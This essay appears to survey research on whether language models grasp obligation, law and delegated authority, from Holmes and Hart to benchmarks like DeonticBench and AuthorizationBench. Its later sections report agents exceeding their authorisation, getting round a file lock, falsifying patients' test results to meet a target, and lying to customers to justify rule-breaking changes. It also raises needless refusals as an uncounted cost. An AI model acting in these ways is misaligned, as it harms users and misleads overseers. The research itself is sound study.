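These rates are very weak evidence about whether models understand obligation. In the same study, human journalists used only 13.5 of the expressions per 10,000 words, about as few as the lowest of the eleven models used when giving advice. That low rate doesn't mean journalists understand duties less well than people on advice forums. The counts also include uses like "she must be tired", which express an inference rather than an obligation. Most importantly, a model could use "must" as often as people do and still apply it to the wrong acts.

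### Human errors and a proxy's errors

People make many of the same mistakes as models. They choose the cards that a rule mentions, accept bad arguments for conclusions they already believe, and take "should" as a sign of obligation. If these errors don't prove that people lack the concept of obligation, they don't prove that models do either. But the same mistake can have different causes in people and in models, so it helps to look at what makes the errors more or less frequent.

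Someone with an imperfect grasp of a norm should make more mistakes as the problem gets longer or contains more negatives. Models do find long rules difficult. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) reports a best score of 44.4% on a hard set of numerical problems about legal rules. But a model could get that score while understanding "must" perfectly well and losing track of the details. A model that relies on a proxy makes errors that depend on the cue it uses. Its answer changes when the wording changes but the normative status does not, or stays the same when the status changes but the cue does not. Llama 3.1 8B's confusion of "not required" with "not permitted" is an error of this second kind, and the length of the problem can't explain it because the phrases are so short.

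Beller (2003), in *The Flexible Use of Deontic Mental Models*, asked 33 students to imagine checking tickets at an open-air concert. They answered each question in two forms, such as "May X enter?" and "Must X stay out?" about a person without a ticket. Their answers did not differ significantly between "may" and "must". When a ticket was the only condition of entry, 92% of their inferences about who had a ticket and who could enter fitted the rule. The students seem to have reasoned from the rule rather than from the word in the question. Giving a model the same pairs of questions, with an invented event and pass, would show whether the model also reasons from the rule.

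The card puzzle could provide another test. Abe and colleagues left out rules that grant permission, such as "if the lamp is on, the visitor is allowed to enter the room", because no card needs to be turned over. A visitor who stays outside does not break this rule, and it does not require visitors to stay out when the lamp is off. A model that understood "allowed" would therefore choose no cards, while one that had only learned to look for violations whenever a rule contains a deontic word would choose the same two cards as it would for "must".

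## Predicting a decision and knowing the law

A landlord who asks her lawyer whether she may evict a tenant usually wants to know what a court would do. In his 1897 lecture *The Path of the Law*, the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes based a theory of law on this observation. By "the law" he meant "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". He advised his audience to look at the law like a bad man who cares nothing for duty but wants to avoid paying damages or going to prison. On this view, a legal duty is a prediction that a court will make people suffer if they do certain things.

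If Holmes was right, a model that could forecast every court's decisions would know the law, whether it had learned the rules or only the patterns in past rulings.

### Hart's objections

H. L. A. Hart replied in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that the prediction theory of law fails for the judge herself. A judge who has to decide whether the tenant must leave cannot do so by predicting her own ruling. She reads the statute and treats it as a reason to rule one way or the other. A trial judge could try to predict what an appeal court would say, but the highest court has no court above it whose ruling it could predict.

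Hart also argued that predictions leave out the internal aspect of rules. Someone who watched a road junction for long enough could learn that cars nearly always stop at a red light, and so predict the traffic well without having the idea of a rule. The drivers treat the red light as a reason to stop, and they use the rule to justify stopping and to criticise anyone who doesn't. A driver who runs a red light can be fined for breaking the rule, but the observer would see only a failed prediction.

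A court's decision can be both final and mistaken. Some of Holmes's followers concluded that the law is whatever courts say it is, since courts have the last word. Hart answered by comparing a court to the scorer in a game, whose decisions are final. The scorer's job is still to apply the scoring rule, and the players can see when he gets it wrong. If the score were whatever he chose to announce, they would be playing a different game.

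Holmes's theory still works quite well for advising clients, which was his purpose. A client needs to know that the local court always misreads a statute, even if the misreading is indefensible. A good forecaster also usually has to learn the rules, because judges' beliefs about the rules strongly influence their decisions. But if judges also respond to things that are not part of the law, such as how likeable a defendant is, a forecaster has to learn those too.

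### Stating a rule without accepting it

Joseph Raz showed that people can say what a rule requires without accepting it. This matters for models because it is doubtful that they accept any rule as a reason for acting, which Hart's account might seem to require. In one of Raz's examples, a meat-eater tells a vegetarian friend, "You should not eat this dish. It contains meat." She is saying what he should do from a vegetarian's point of view, though she doesn't think that eating meat is wrong. She isn't predicting what he will do, since he may be about to take a bite. Raz called her remark a *detached statement*, and he thought that lawyers and law teachers make such statements all the time.

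Detached statements seem to be enough for a model to represent what the law permits. They are normative propositions, and a model that could reliably produce true ones would have the information a lawyer has, even without any commitment to the law.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) makes the stronger claim that language models take part in the "form of life" that is the law. Ludwig Wittgenstein used the phrase for the shared activities that give words their meaning. The paper's evidence is that models can use principles as vague as "good for humanity" to give safer and more helpful answers. This shows that models can apply the principles as well as recite them, but it doesn't show that they take part in the form of life, because a hired adviser can apply a code skilfully while thinking it foolish.

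A detached speaker can report less when the rules leave a question open. If two readings of a statute are equally good, there is no single correct answer, and someone has to choose. A model that confidently picks one is doing more than stating the law, even if its answer sounds like legal advice.

### When past decisions point the wrong way

Suppose the gardening club takes away any plot that a member leaves uncultivated for 90 days, not counting December to February. The committee has decided 200 such cases, and a model has learned from the facts and outcome of each one. It will probably match the outcome of most new cases, but there are two situations in which the record would mislead it about the rule:

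| | What the record suggests | What the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| The members have just cut the limit to 60 days, and someone neglects a plot for 75 days in summer | She keeps the plot | She loses it |
| The committee has always forgotten to exclude winter, and someone neglects a plot for 100 days from 1 December | She loses the plot | She keeps it |

After the limit changes, the record is a bad guide to both the rule and, if the committee applies the new limit, the next decision. Holmes could accept this, because a good prophet would take the members' vote into account. The winter case is harder for him because the record correctly predicts that the member will lose her plot, even though the committee will be wrong to take it.

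The winter case would therefore be a good test of whether a model can distinguish the law from the likely decision, because a model that knew both the rules and the committee's habits would expect the committee to break the rules. The tester also has to know how the legal system treats mistaken decisions, since where courts follow precedent, a long line of them can eventually become the law.

If nearly all recorded prosecutions ended in conviction, a model could score well by always predicting "guilty". To counter this "guilty bias", *PROSE* (2026) uses a language model to rewrite the facts of a case so that the charge fails. The rewrite changes as little as possible, for instance by turning an attack into self-defence while keeping the same people and a plausible order of events. It must not contain phrases such as "not guilty", so that a model trained on it has to respond to the facts.

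### Supplying the rules

A model that is given the rules has less need to rely on past decisions. Dou and colleagues built their April 2026 benchmark, DeonticBench, on this basis. Each of its 6,232 tasks supplies the relevant rules, the facts of a case and a question. Of these tasks, 5,314 are about housing law in the American states, 376 about federal tax, 300 about airline baggage fees and 242 about immigration appeals.

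Some tax questions ask for the amount someone owes. Others ask whether a claim follows from the statute and the facts, such as the claim that Alice's exemption for 2015 is $4,000. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025), which used an earlier version of the same tax cases, contrasts these cases with ordinary math problems. The rules of arithmetic are the same everywhere and models learn them in training, but a legislature could have set a different exemption, so a model has to get the figure from the document.

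Dou and colleagues tested eight general-purpose models (GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, o3, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-235B) and three models specialised in writing code. They published scores for "hard" subsets of 28 to 80 problems. On the hard tax calculations, the best general-purpose model, o3, scored 44.4%, and the best coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, scored 45.8%.

The yes-or-no questions were scored with *macro-F1*, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to how well a model identifies the yeses and the noes. The best score on the hard housing questions was about 47, no better than tossing a coin. When models answered these questions directly, they scored between 17 and 32, far worse than chance.

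The way the researchers chose the hard problems helps explain this. They ran o3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 twice on every problem and kept the problems where at least one attempt failed. People then removed the ambiguous ones. The scores are therefore useful for comparing methods and finding weaknesses, but they greatly understate how often these models would correctly answer an ordinary question about housing law.

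The errors also varied by subject. When GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 failed every attempt at a housing problem, it was nearly always because they had applied the wrong rule. In the tax calculations, they more often got a fact wrong, such as whether someone was filing as married or single.

### Translating rules into a program

The models answered either directly or by translating the rules and facts into Prolog, a programming language based on logic, for a computer to run. Some of the Prolog prompts included worked examples. The baggage and tax calculation rows show the percentage of correct answers, and the yes-or-no rows show macro-F1:

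| Task | Model | Direct answer | Prolog, no examples | Prolog with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baggage fees | o3 | 37.8 | 18.5 | 90.8 |
| Baggage fees | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.2 | 5.7 | 85.8 |
| Tax calculation | o3 | 33.5 | 44.4 | 15.2 |
| Tax calculation | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41.2 | 21.9 | 21.6 |
| Yes-or-no tax questions | o3 | 59.5 | 32.3 | 29.5 |
| Yes-or-no tax questions | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0 | 43.9 | 28.7 |

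Worked examples may have helped so much with baggage because the policy stays the same from case to case, so a model can reuse the example program and change only the details of the bags. That doesn't explain why the examples made o3 much worse at tax, where the statute also stays the same. The differences in the tax calculations are also not very precise. With only 35 hard problems, o3's score of 44.4% has a 95% confidence interval from about 29% to 60%.

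The comparison is also somewhat biased against Prolog, because the researchers picked out hard problems using only attempts to write Prolog. If they had picked the problems that models got wrong when answering directly, Prolog might have done better on the yes-or-no tax questions. The same bias makes its success with baggage fees more impressive.

In newer experiments on the hard problems, *DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026) put the statute in a searchable file instead of pasting all of it into the prompt. With the better of the two main setups, GPT-5.2's score on the tax calculations rose from 30% to 60% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 36% to 54%. The models could also run code to do the arithmetic, which may account for part of the gain. Open-weight models got worse. Qwen3.5-35B, for example, fell from 34% to 11%. But *DAR* counted any attempt that took longer than ten minutes as wrong,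 so some of these failures may be attempts that ran out of time.

They ran GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning switched off, and all the models in both studies are well behind the strongest ones of late 2026. A score of 60% is therefore a poor estimate of what current models can do. The increase from 30% to 60% is more informative because the only change was in how GPT-5.2 could read the rules and work on the problem. Many of its earlier failures evidently came from difficulty finding and applying the right provisions in a long text, not from lacking a concept of obligation.

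### Immigration appeals

The immigration questions in DeonticBench measure how well a model predicts the decisions of the US Administrative Appeals Office, because the office's decision is treated as the correct answer. If the office misapplied the law, a model that applied it correctly would be marked wrong.

Dou and colleagues collected 6,483 decisions from 2022 to 2025, of which about a fifth favoured the person appealing. They chose 121 appeals that succeeded and 121 that failed, counting an appeal as successful if the office sent the case back for reconsideration. GPT-5-mini then summarised the facts of each case, leaving out the office's analysis, and people revised the summaries.

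On the 28 hard cases, GPT-5.1 did best, scoring 71.5 when it answered directly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 7.2 when it answered directly and 63 when it wrote Prolog. The scoring counts unreadable answers as wrong, so the 7.2 may reflect how Claude presented its answers more than how well it knows immigration law.

The year of an appeal can serve as a proxy for its outcome. All 24 of the appeals from 2025 succeeded, as did 17 of the 19 from 2023, while most of those from 2022 and 2024 failed. Guessing the more common outcome for each year would get 160 of the 242 cases right, or 66%. Guessing the same way within the hard set would give a macro-F1 of about 75, which is higher than GPT-5.1's score. Working out these guesses requires knowing the outcomes, and nothing suggests that any model did this. But a model trained on such cases could do well by learning which outcome was more common in each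 year.

### Giving models a judge's task

Experiments on judges allow a cleaner comparison because researchers can change the law and keep the rest of the case the same. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, gave models a case that 61 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment by Klerman and Spamann. In the case, a car crash leaves a passenger badly injured, with $750,000 in damages for things like pain and scarring. Kansas law limits such damages to $250,000 and Nebraska law does not, so the judge has to decide which state's law applies.

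A Wyoming court must apply the law of the state where the crash happened. A South Dakota court applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which the experimenters took to be the state where the driver and passenger both lived. The case had eight versions, which differed in the court, the place of the crash and which of the two people was more likeable. The crash never happened in the state where they lived.

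In all 200 runs, GPT-5 gave the answer that the experimenters considered correct, and Gemini 3 Pro also did so every time. The judges did so 52% of the time. They seem to have disliked the limit on damages, since they applied it in 31% of their decisions, while the experimenters thought it applied in 46%.

GPT-4.1 was right exactly half the time. In every run, it applied the law of the state where the two people lived, which was always correct in South Dakota and never correct in Wyoming. By changing the rule, Posner and Saran showed that it wasn't following the law. If they had tested it only on South Dakota cases, it would have had a perfect score and they might have concluded the opposite.

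The experiment also happened to test whether GPT-5 would answer from the rules it was given. The Kansas Supreme Court struck down the state's limit on damages in 2019, after the judges had taken part, but the materials still described the old law. When Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 the materials and asked whether Kansas had a limit, it said yes every time. This would be strong evidence if GPT-5 had learned about the 2019 ruling in training. Posner and Saran think it had not, because it could not continue the ruling's opening passage. But most lawyers who know about a ruling could not recite it either. Testing GPT-5 on an invented statute would avoid this problem.

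Perfect scores also depend on the experimenters being right about the law, and Posner and Saran have doubts about South Dakota. Under its standard, which lists several factors, a shared home state is only "likely" to be decisive. One judge chose Kansas law because the crash, the car rental and the medical treatment had all been in Kansas, which seems a defensible reading. On average across the four versions for each court, the judges gave the expected answer about 77% of the time under Wyoming's rule but only 45% under South Dakota's standard. Much of their apparent failure to follow the law therefore came from cases in which the law left room for judgement. GPT-5 gave the same kind of answer in those cases 100 times out of 100, but this consistency doesn't show that it represented another answer as legally open.

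### Deciding a case and forecasting the decision

Posner and Saran had previously asked a model both to decide a case and to predict how judges would decide it. In *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026), GPT-4o decided the appeal of a military commander convicted of helping others to commit war crimes. The legal question was whether the prosecution had to prove that he had directed his help specifically towards the crimes. Some versions of the case included a precedent that required this proof, and others included one that did not. The defendant either regretted the war and worked for reconciliation or ridiculed the tribunal, a difference in character that the experimenters regarded as legally irrelevant.

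When the precedent supported the conviction, GPT-4o upheld it in all 25 runs for the remorseful defendant and in 24 of 25 for the scornful one. Federal judges who had decided the same appeal in an earlier experiment upheld the conviction 40% of the time for the remorseful defendant and every time for the scornful one.

Posner and Saran then asked GPT-4o to forecast how many of 25 federal judges would uphold the conviction. Its forecast was 18 in three versions of the case and 17 in the fourth. GPT-4o had used the precedent when deciding the case itself, but its forecasts barely changed with the precedent or the defendant. By Holmes's standard, it had very little knowledge of the law that these judges would apply, whereas by Hart's it had reasonably good knowledge of the relevant law and was bad at predicting judges.

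Only 31 judges took part, about eight for each version, so a figure like 40% is rough. GPT-4o is also an old model, and Posner and Saran reran the main experiment with newer ones but did not report new forecasts. The newer results do show that a model can follow precedent and still decide very differently from judges. Gemini 3 Pro consistently responded to the precedent, but its rates of upholding the conviction differed from the judges' by about 60 percentage points on average, compared with 21 for GPT-4o. However, the precedents were persuasive rather than binding, so a judge who rejected one was not necessarily wrong.

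Posner and Saran suggest that models learn the "official story" of judging. None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, even though it seems to have influenced them. Judicial opinions and textbooks describe judges applying rules, so a model trained on them would learn to apply rules but learn much less about what else influences judges. In a lecture reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner presented this gap between the official story and how judges actually decide as an obstacle to replacing them with AI. The gap matters much less for a model that only has to represent the rules. Judges use opinions to justify their rulings, so opinions contain the internal side of law that Hart said predictions leave out.

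GPT-4o could sometimes take another judge's point of view. It read Lon Fuller's story of five fictional judges who disagree about whether to convict trapped cavers who killed and ate a companion. Asked how these judges would rule in the war crimes appeal, it predicted that two would uphold the conviction, two would reverse it and one would not decide. It could make something like a detached statement about each judge's philosophy, but when Posner and Saran told it to decide the appeal itself using each philosophy, it upheld the conviction every time.

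*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with lay people and legal professionals in six experiments covering about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and ignored the law when told to do justice, while people weighed one against the other. Asking the models to predict judges' decisions made them somewhat less rigid, but they remained far more rigid than people.

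Posner and Saran infer that GPT-4o is a worse judge than the professionals, because law students decided the appeal much as it did and nobody thinks students make better judges. This doesn't quite follow, because students could be worse judges overall and still be better at ignoring a defendant's character.

### The text of a rule and its purpose

Following the law also requires deciding what a rule covers, and its wording and its purpose can give different answers. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, asked people and models about rules such as a restaurant's ban on dogs, which the owner introduced to stop noisy pets from disturbing customers. In each case, they rated how far they agreed that someone had broken the rule:

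| | Breaks the text | Defeats the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| A woman brings a noisy dog | Yes | Yes |
| A disabled man brings a well-behaved service dog | Yes | No |
| A woman brings a squawking parrot | No | Yes |
| A man brings a friend to lunch | No | No |

The models might have memorized published versions of these cases, so the researchers wrote new ones that first appeared online after the first four models' training data ended. The ratings of the 115 people and all four models still depended on both the text and the purpose of the rule. On a seven-point scale, breaking the text of a rule raised people's ratings by about 3.1 points in the old cases and 2.8 in the new ones. The models' ratings also depended less on the text in the new cases. Nobody had expected this difference, so the models are unlikely to have learned it from earlier studies.

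Four newer and cheaper models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini, gave similar results. Reversing the rating scale or rewording the instructions changed the size of the effects, but text and purpose always affected the ratings. The models' average ratings typically correlated at 0.91 with people's. This correlation is a little inflated because text and purpose agree in half the cases, which almost anyone would get right.

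*Not ready for the bench* (2025) reached a much less favourable conclusion about models that interpret legal texts. Changing the format of a question could completely change a model's interpretation, and its judgements correlated only weakly to moderately with people's. Part of the disagreement may arise because Nunes and colleagues averaged over many runs, which hides some of the instability a person would meet when asking a question once.

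Surrounding rules can also affect a model's verdict. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) asked models whether particular behaviour violated a rule, first showing them the rule alone and then as one of 57. Depending on the model, the verdicts changed significantly for 65% to 79% of the rules, and models tended to be more lenient when they saw the full set. Some leniency could be correct, since one rule may contain an exception to another. But many of the largest changes concerned rules of style such as "Be creative", and the other rules probably don't affect whether an answer is creative.

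In an experiment from the same study, Claude 3 Opus said that people had broken a rule in about nine out of ten cases where they violated only its text. That is a reasonable way to judge a man who takes his guide dog into a restaurant with a no-dogs sign, if the question is only whether he broke the owner's rule. But many countries require restaurants to admit guide dogs, so the owner may have no right to turn him away. A model asked "May I bring my guide dog in?" should therefore consider both the sign and the law.

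## Offices, powers and delegated authority

Offices are the hardest case for a model that learns from data, because an appointment or removal can change who holds one before anyone's conduct changes. A restaurant's ban on dogs may stay the same for years, but the power to make an exception passes to someone else whenever the owner appoints a new manager. People start turning up in jeans when a dress code dies out, but nothing in the treasurer's spending gave any warning that the gardening club would vote her out.

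### General knowledge and current facts

Suppose Ana was the club's treasurer and Ben has succeeded her. Answering "May Ana pay this £400 invoice?" takes general knowledge, such as how clubs appoint treasurers and what powers a treasurer loses on leaving office. A language model can learn that from text about thousands of clubs. It also needs to know this club's spending limit, which is £500, and who is treasurer today. The limit may stay the same for decades, but a single vote can replace the treasurer.

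More data about the past can make the wrong answer look more certain. If five years of newsletters call Ana the treasurer 60 times and the minutes mention Ben's election once, a simple count favours Ana by 60 to 1. A model that represented the office would name Ben, because his election overrides the earlier references to Ana. But if the election took place after the model's training data ended, the model would need a record or a message reporting the result, however well it represented elections. Retraining it on the minutes would help only until the next election.

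In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, Wu and Gong (2026) tested agents, which are language models that can act through tools, for example by sending emails. The agents worked for an invented company with three contacts called John Chen: a lawyer who no longer acted for the company, a lawyer who still did, and an employee. The agents could not look up which contacts were still active. In risky cases, five models broke the company's policies in 286 of 300 runs (95.3%). This is weak evidence of how well the models understand authority, because the researchers had hidden the facts that determined whether an action was allowed and had told the agents to get things done without unnecessary questions.

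When Wu and Gong added the company's general rules to the prompt but still withheld the facts about people and documents, the rate fell to 40.7%. Caution probably explains some of this fall, because an agent that has the rules can decline to act or ask for more information. The study counted violations in harmless cases but not needless refusals, so it doesn't show how much legitimate work the agents stopped doing. Only 7 of the 60 risky cases concerned inactive contacts or expired engagements, and many of the others concerned confidential documents.

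An experiment in Santos-Grueiro (2026), *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, resembles the club's vote more closely. In some tasks, an approval lapsed while the agent was working and nothing else changed. The prompt stated the rule about authorisation. When agents received notice of the lapse in time, those based on GPT, Claude Fable and Claude Sonnet avoided nearly all unauthorised actions, while those based on Qwen and Gemma avoided fewer. Without notice, all five mostly went ahead, even when they had a tool that would have revealed the lapse.

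The stronger models could therefore use, or at least react to, information that an approval had lapsed, but they rarely looked for it. The systems around the models often don't check for lapsed approvals either. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, found ways to grant and check permissions but almost none to withdraw them, let them expire or check whether the authority behind an action was still current.

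Delegation makes the record more complicated. Suppose Ana, while treasurer, authorised a volunteer called Dev to order seeds on the club's account. In one version of the story only Ana authorised him, and in another the secretary had separately done so. Dev may order seeds in both versions before Ana's removal on Saturday. If the club's rules end a delegate's authority when the person who granted it loses theirs, he remains authorised after her removal only in the second version.

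*ResidualAuth* (2026) points out that two histories of grants can give everyone the same permissions today but different ones after the next withdrawal. A list of who may do what is therefore not enough to work out what a withdrawal will change. The record must also preserve who granted what, or at least every difference that could affect permissions later.

### Power, permission and physical ability

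In 1996, Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot published a formal account of institutional power. They wrote E*ₓA* for "agent *x* brings about *A*", and E*ₓA* ⇒ₛ E*ₓF* for "in institution *s*, *x*'s bringing about *A* counts as *x*'s bringing about *F*". If *x* chairs a club, *A* might be a bang on the table and *F* the closing of the meeting. The arrow means that the club's rules treat the bang as closing the meeting, not that the noise causes the closing. The subscripts *x* and *s* matter because the same bang may count for nothing from another person or in another club.

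In *Specifying Norm-Governed Computational Societies*, Artikis, Sergot and Pitt use this account to separate power from permission and physical ability. They call an act *valid* if the agent had the power to perform it at the time. Anyone at an auction can raise a hand, but the price changes only if that person has the power to bid at that moment.

They found no fixed relationship between power and permission. Suppose a club's rules forbid the chair to close a meeting before the members have voted on the accounts, but say that a meeting is closed once the chair bangs the table:

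| Who tries to bang the table | Able to | Has the power to close the meeting | Permitted to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chair, after the vote | Yes | Yes | Yes | The meeting closes |
| The chair, before the vote | Yes | Yes | No | The meeting closes, and the chair has broken a rule |
| A bored child | Yes | No | Yes | Noise |
| The chair, after the vote, on a failed video link | No | Yes | Yes | The meeting stays open |

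Sound recordings of the first three cases would be much the same, so a learner with only the recordings could not distinguish the bang that closed the meeting properly from the one that closed it in breach of the rules or the one that did nothing.

Sanctions can also change people's powers. Artikis and colleagues give the example of an auction house that bars anyone who bids out of turn from entering other auctions. A learner may therefore need the bidder's disciplinary record as well as the auction's rules to tell whether a bid is valid.

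### A broker who can sell but has no power to

Marino, Sileno and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability*, describe a system that keeps what people can do separate from their powers and duties. It represents possible actions with a *Petri net*, a diagram in which tokens move between places and an action is possible only when the right tokens are present. A separate list records everyone's current powers and duties. Each action updates that list by a simple rule:

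new list = (old list − whatever the action ends) + whatever the action creates

Their example is loosely based on a dispute over a Star Wars Lego collection. An owner leaves goods with a broker, who has the power to sell them from the start but cannot actually do so until the owner gives the instruction. If the broker goes bankrupt, a creditor may seize the goods. The researchers simplified the law, but the example shows how the two parts of the system can separate:

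| Step | Change to the list of powers and duties | Can the broker sell? | Power to sell? | Duty to sell? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The broker has the power to sell | No | Yes | No |
| The owner instructs the broker | Creates the broker's duty to sell and ends the owner's power to instruct | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The broker goes bankrupt | Ends the broker's power to sell and creates the creditor's power to seize | Yes | No | Yes |
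| The creditor seizes the goods | Ends the creditor's power to seize | No | No | Yes |

Under the rules, bankruptcy ends the broker's power to sell the goods but not his duty to sell them. While the goods are still in the shop, he can still hand them to a customer, just as Ana's password still works after the vote. Once the creditor has taken them, the broker cannot perform his duty. Marino and colleagues want designers to find such faults in the rules before anyone uses the system.

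They also prove that changing the rules about powers and duties never changes which actions are possible in the Petri net. A learner that represented only the possible actions would therefore be in the same state whatever those rules were. For example, it could represent that the broker had gone bankrupt but not that he had lost the power to sell.

This system leaves out one part of Jones and Sergot's account, that an act done without power does not have its institutional effect. On their account, if the bankrupt broker sells the goods anyway, the customer does not own them. The system's rules apply whoever performs the action, so the sale still ends the broker's duty to sell. The system can report that he acted without power, but it does not determine whether the customer owns the goods.

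### How often agents exceed their authority

People who delegate work to an agent usually give it an instruction and expect it to work out the limits, rather than writing out its powers and duties. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AuthorizationBench, a benchmark that tests how well agents infer those limits. Each task has an *authorisation contract* with three parts: the user's instruction, the criteria for completing the task, and one or more acts that the user did not authorise.

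In one task, a user asks for help with a programming error and lets the agent consult an online forum. The contract does not authorise the agent to post from the user's account. In a test run, the agent posted a reply containing sensitive code and then gave the user the correct fix. The benchmark scored the run as complete but out of scope.

The researchers developed 286 tasks from 44 documented cases of agents overstepping. They ran GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 on these tasks at two levels of reasoning effort and in three *harnesses* (the software that connects a model to its tools), for a total of 6,864 runs. The agents could always complete the task without overstepping, but nothing physically stopped them from overstepping.

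| Runs | Share in which the agent exceeded its authority |
|---|---|
| All runs | 19.2% |
| Low reasoning effort | 19.3% |
| High reasoning effort | 19.1% |
| Unauthorised act would cause direct harm | 17.9% |
| Unauthorised act would not cause direct harm | 20.8% |
| Agent consulted the user before finishing | 14.0% |
| Agent did not | 21.6% |

The figures on harm come from 91 matched pairs of tasks and did not differ to a statistically significant degree. Judging agents only by the damage they did would miss many of these failures, such as archiving unimportant emails when the user had asked only for suggestions.

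The lower rate among agents that consulted the user is a correlation. It held when Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area, but agents may have asked more often in tasks where the limit was easier to notice. Part of the difference could also come from the user's answers. A simulated user refused any unauthorised act the agent proposed, so an agent might learn the limit by asking.

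The researchers modelled the tasks on known failures, so the 19.2% figure does not estimate how often agents overstep in everyday use. The benchmark also checked only for the acts listed in each contract. A human reviewer agreed with the automated judge on 97 of 100 runs. In one of the other three, the user had asked the AI agent to send some show dates to a booking agent, and it also sent the venue, city and ticket tier. The reviewer thought this went beyond the instruction, but the judge did not. Reasonable users might also disagree, so some of these limits may be too unclear for a model to follow exactly.

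AuthorizationBench mainly tests permission rather than institutional power. When an agent posts from the user's account without permission, the post still appears under the user's name. No one gains or loses an office during the tasks, so a good score would not show that a model could track who is treasurer.

### Knowing a limit and keeping to it

An agent that oversteps may have failed to work out the limit, or it may have represented the limit and crossed it anyway. Ana could pay an invoice at five past twelve because nobody had told her about the vote or because she was angry about it, and the bank statement would be the same. Conduct alone doesn't show that an agent didn't know its limit. AuthorizationBench hid the limits from the agents, so either explanation could account for its results.

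Asking the same model to state the limit would help to separate the two. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) used a similar comparison for a different question, whether a task requires a tool. Applied to authority, it gives four combinations:

| | Agent keeps to the limit | Agent crosses the limit |
|---|---|---|
| **States the limit correctly** | Knows it and keeps to it | Can work it out but doesn't keep to it |
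| **States it wrongly** | Caution or luck | Probably ignorance |

Asking the agent about a limit before it starts might remind it of the limit, and asking afterwards might lead it to defend what it did. It would be better to copy the whole session just before the unauthorised act, ask one copy whether the user has authorised that act, and let the other copy continue. The tester should also ask about authorised acts, since a model that always answered "no" would otherwise seem to know every limit. Even then, a correct answer would show only that the model could work out the limit when asked, and it might not have done so while working.

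In *From Knowing to Acting*, on tasks that always required a tool, a Qwen3 model without extended reasoning often judged correctly that it needed one and then didn't use it. Such cases exceeded the reverse, in which the model used a tool after judging that it didn't need one, by 43 percentage points. In the version that reasoned first, the difference was only 2 points. AuthorizationBench found no comparable benefit from more reasoning. The models and tasks were different, but this suggests that its agents did not fail mainly because they acted too quickly to apply a limit they had already worked out.

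Stating the limit in the instructions is a simpler control. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports a test in which Claude Code, a programming agent, never overstepped when the prompt stated what it was authorised to do, but overstepped at a rate of 17.1% when that statement was removed. The result mainly shows that Claude Code could keep to a stated limit and often failed to infer an unstated one. The review suggests that the agent was matching a sentence instead of inferring the limits from the task, but a person would also overstep less when told the limits.

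Other agents cross even stated limits. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, continued 100 real programming sessions so that the agent needed to edit a file and found it locked. The agent could remove the lock, but it was unclear whether it was allowed to. All three models sometimes got round it. After Lim and Neo added an explicit prohibition to the project's standing instructions, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped getting round the lock entirely, but Kimi K3 still sometimes did. GPT-5.6 Terra, which had got round the lock most often, probably had not treated it as a prohibition. Kimi K3 is less likely to have been unaware that it was prohibited from getting round the lock, though it could have overlooked the instruction in a long session.

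In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) gave agents targets that were hard to meet honestly, such as inviting 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial when only 30 qualified. One agent changed the test results of the other 25 patients on file. The researchers later showed each model its own runs and asked it to judge them. Each of the eleven models that had committed violations judged between 61% and 96% of its own violating runs unethical.

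This is good evidence that models can recognise many of their violations, but it falls short of the control because the models judged finished runs, in which the falsified records were easy to see, and judged ethics rather than authority. The measure also covers only violating runs, so a model that condemned every run would score 100%.

The most direct evidence comes from *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026), which tested models on pairs of tasks that differed in one fact, such as a line in a policy or a message from the owner, that determined whether an action was authorised. After reading that the action was unauthorised, Gemma-4 still took it in 13% of runs, gpt-oss in 5%, Muse in 3% and Qwen3.8 in 2%. The models had received the relevant fact in these runs, but they may not have understood it.

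Fayyazi and colleagues therefore trained a probe on the models' activations just before they acted. The probe scored a violation higher than an authorised action of the same kind about 92% of the time. So the models' internal states usually differed between authorised and unauthorised actions, even when the models went on to violate the limit. However, a classifier that read only the text did slightly better, at about 94%, so the probe may have picked up the wording of the deciding fact. As with other probes, its success also doesn't show that the models used the information.

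What agents say around a violation may also indicate whether they represent permissions. Some of these agents acted without authorisation and then asked for permission as if they had not yet acted, which would be odd if they did not represent the need for permission. The researchers also examined older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in simulated customer service. Before 26% of 227 changes that broke the rules, the agent told the customer something false that would have made the change permissible, such as that the customer had booked less than 24 hours ago. No agent did this before any of the 667 permitted changes.

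The agents evidently had some grasp of what the rules required, since they falsely stated that the missing condition was met. But an agent that had misread the booking date would make the same statement and sincerely conclude that the change was allowed. Asking a copy of the agent when the customer had booked, without mentioning the change, would help show whether the agent had misread the date or knowingly misstated it to justify the change.

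## Supplying norms explicitly and its limits

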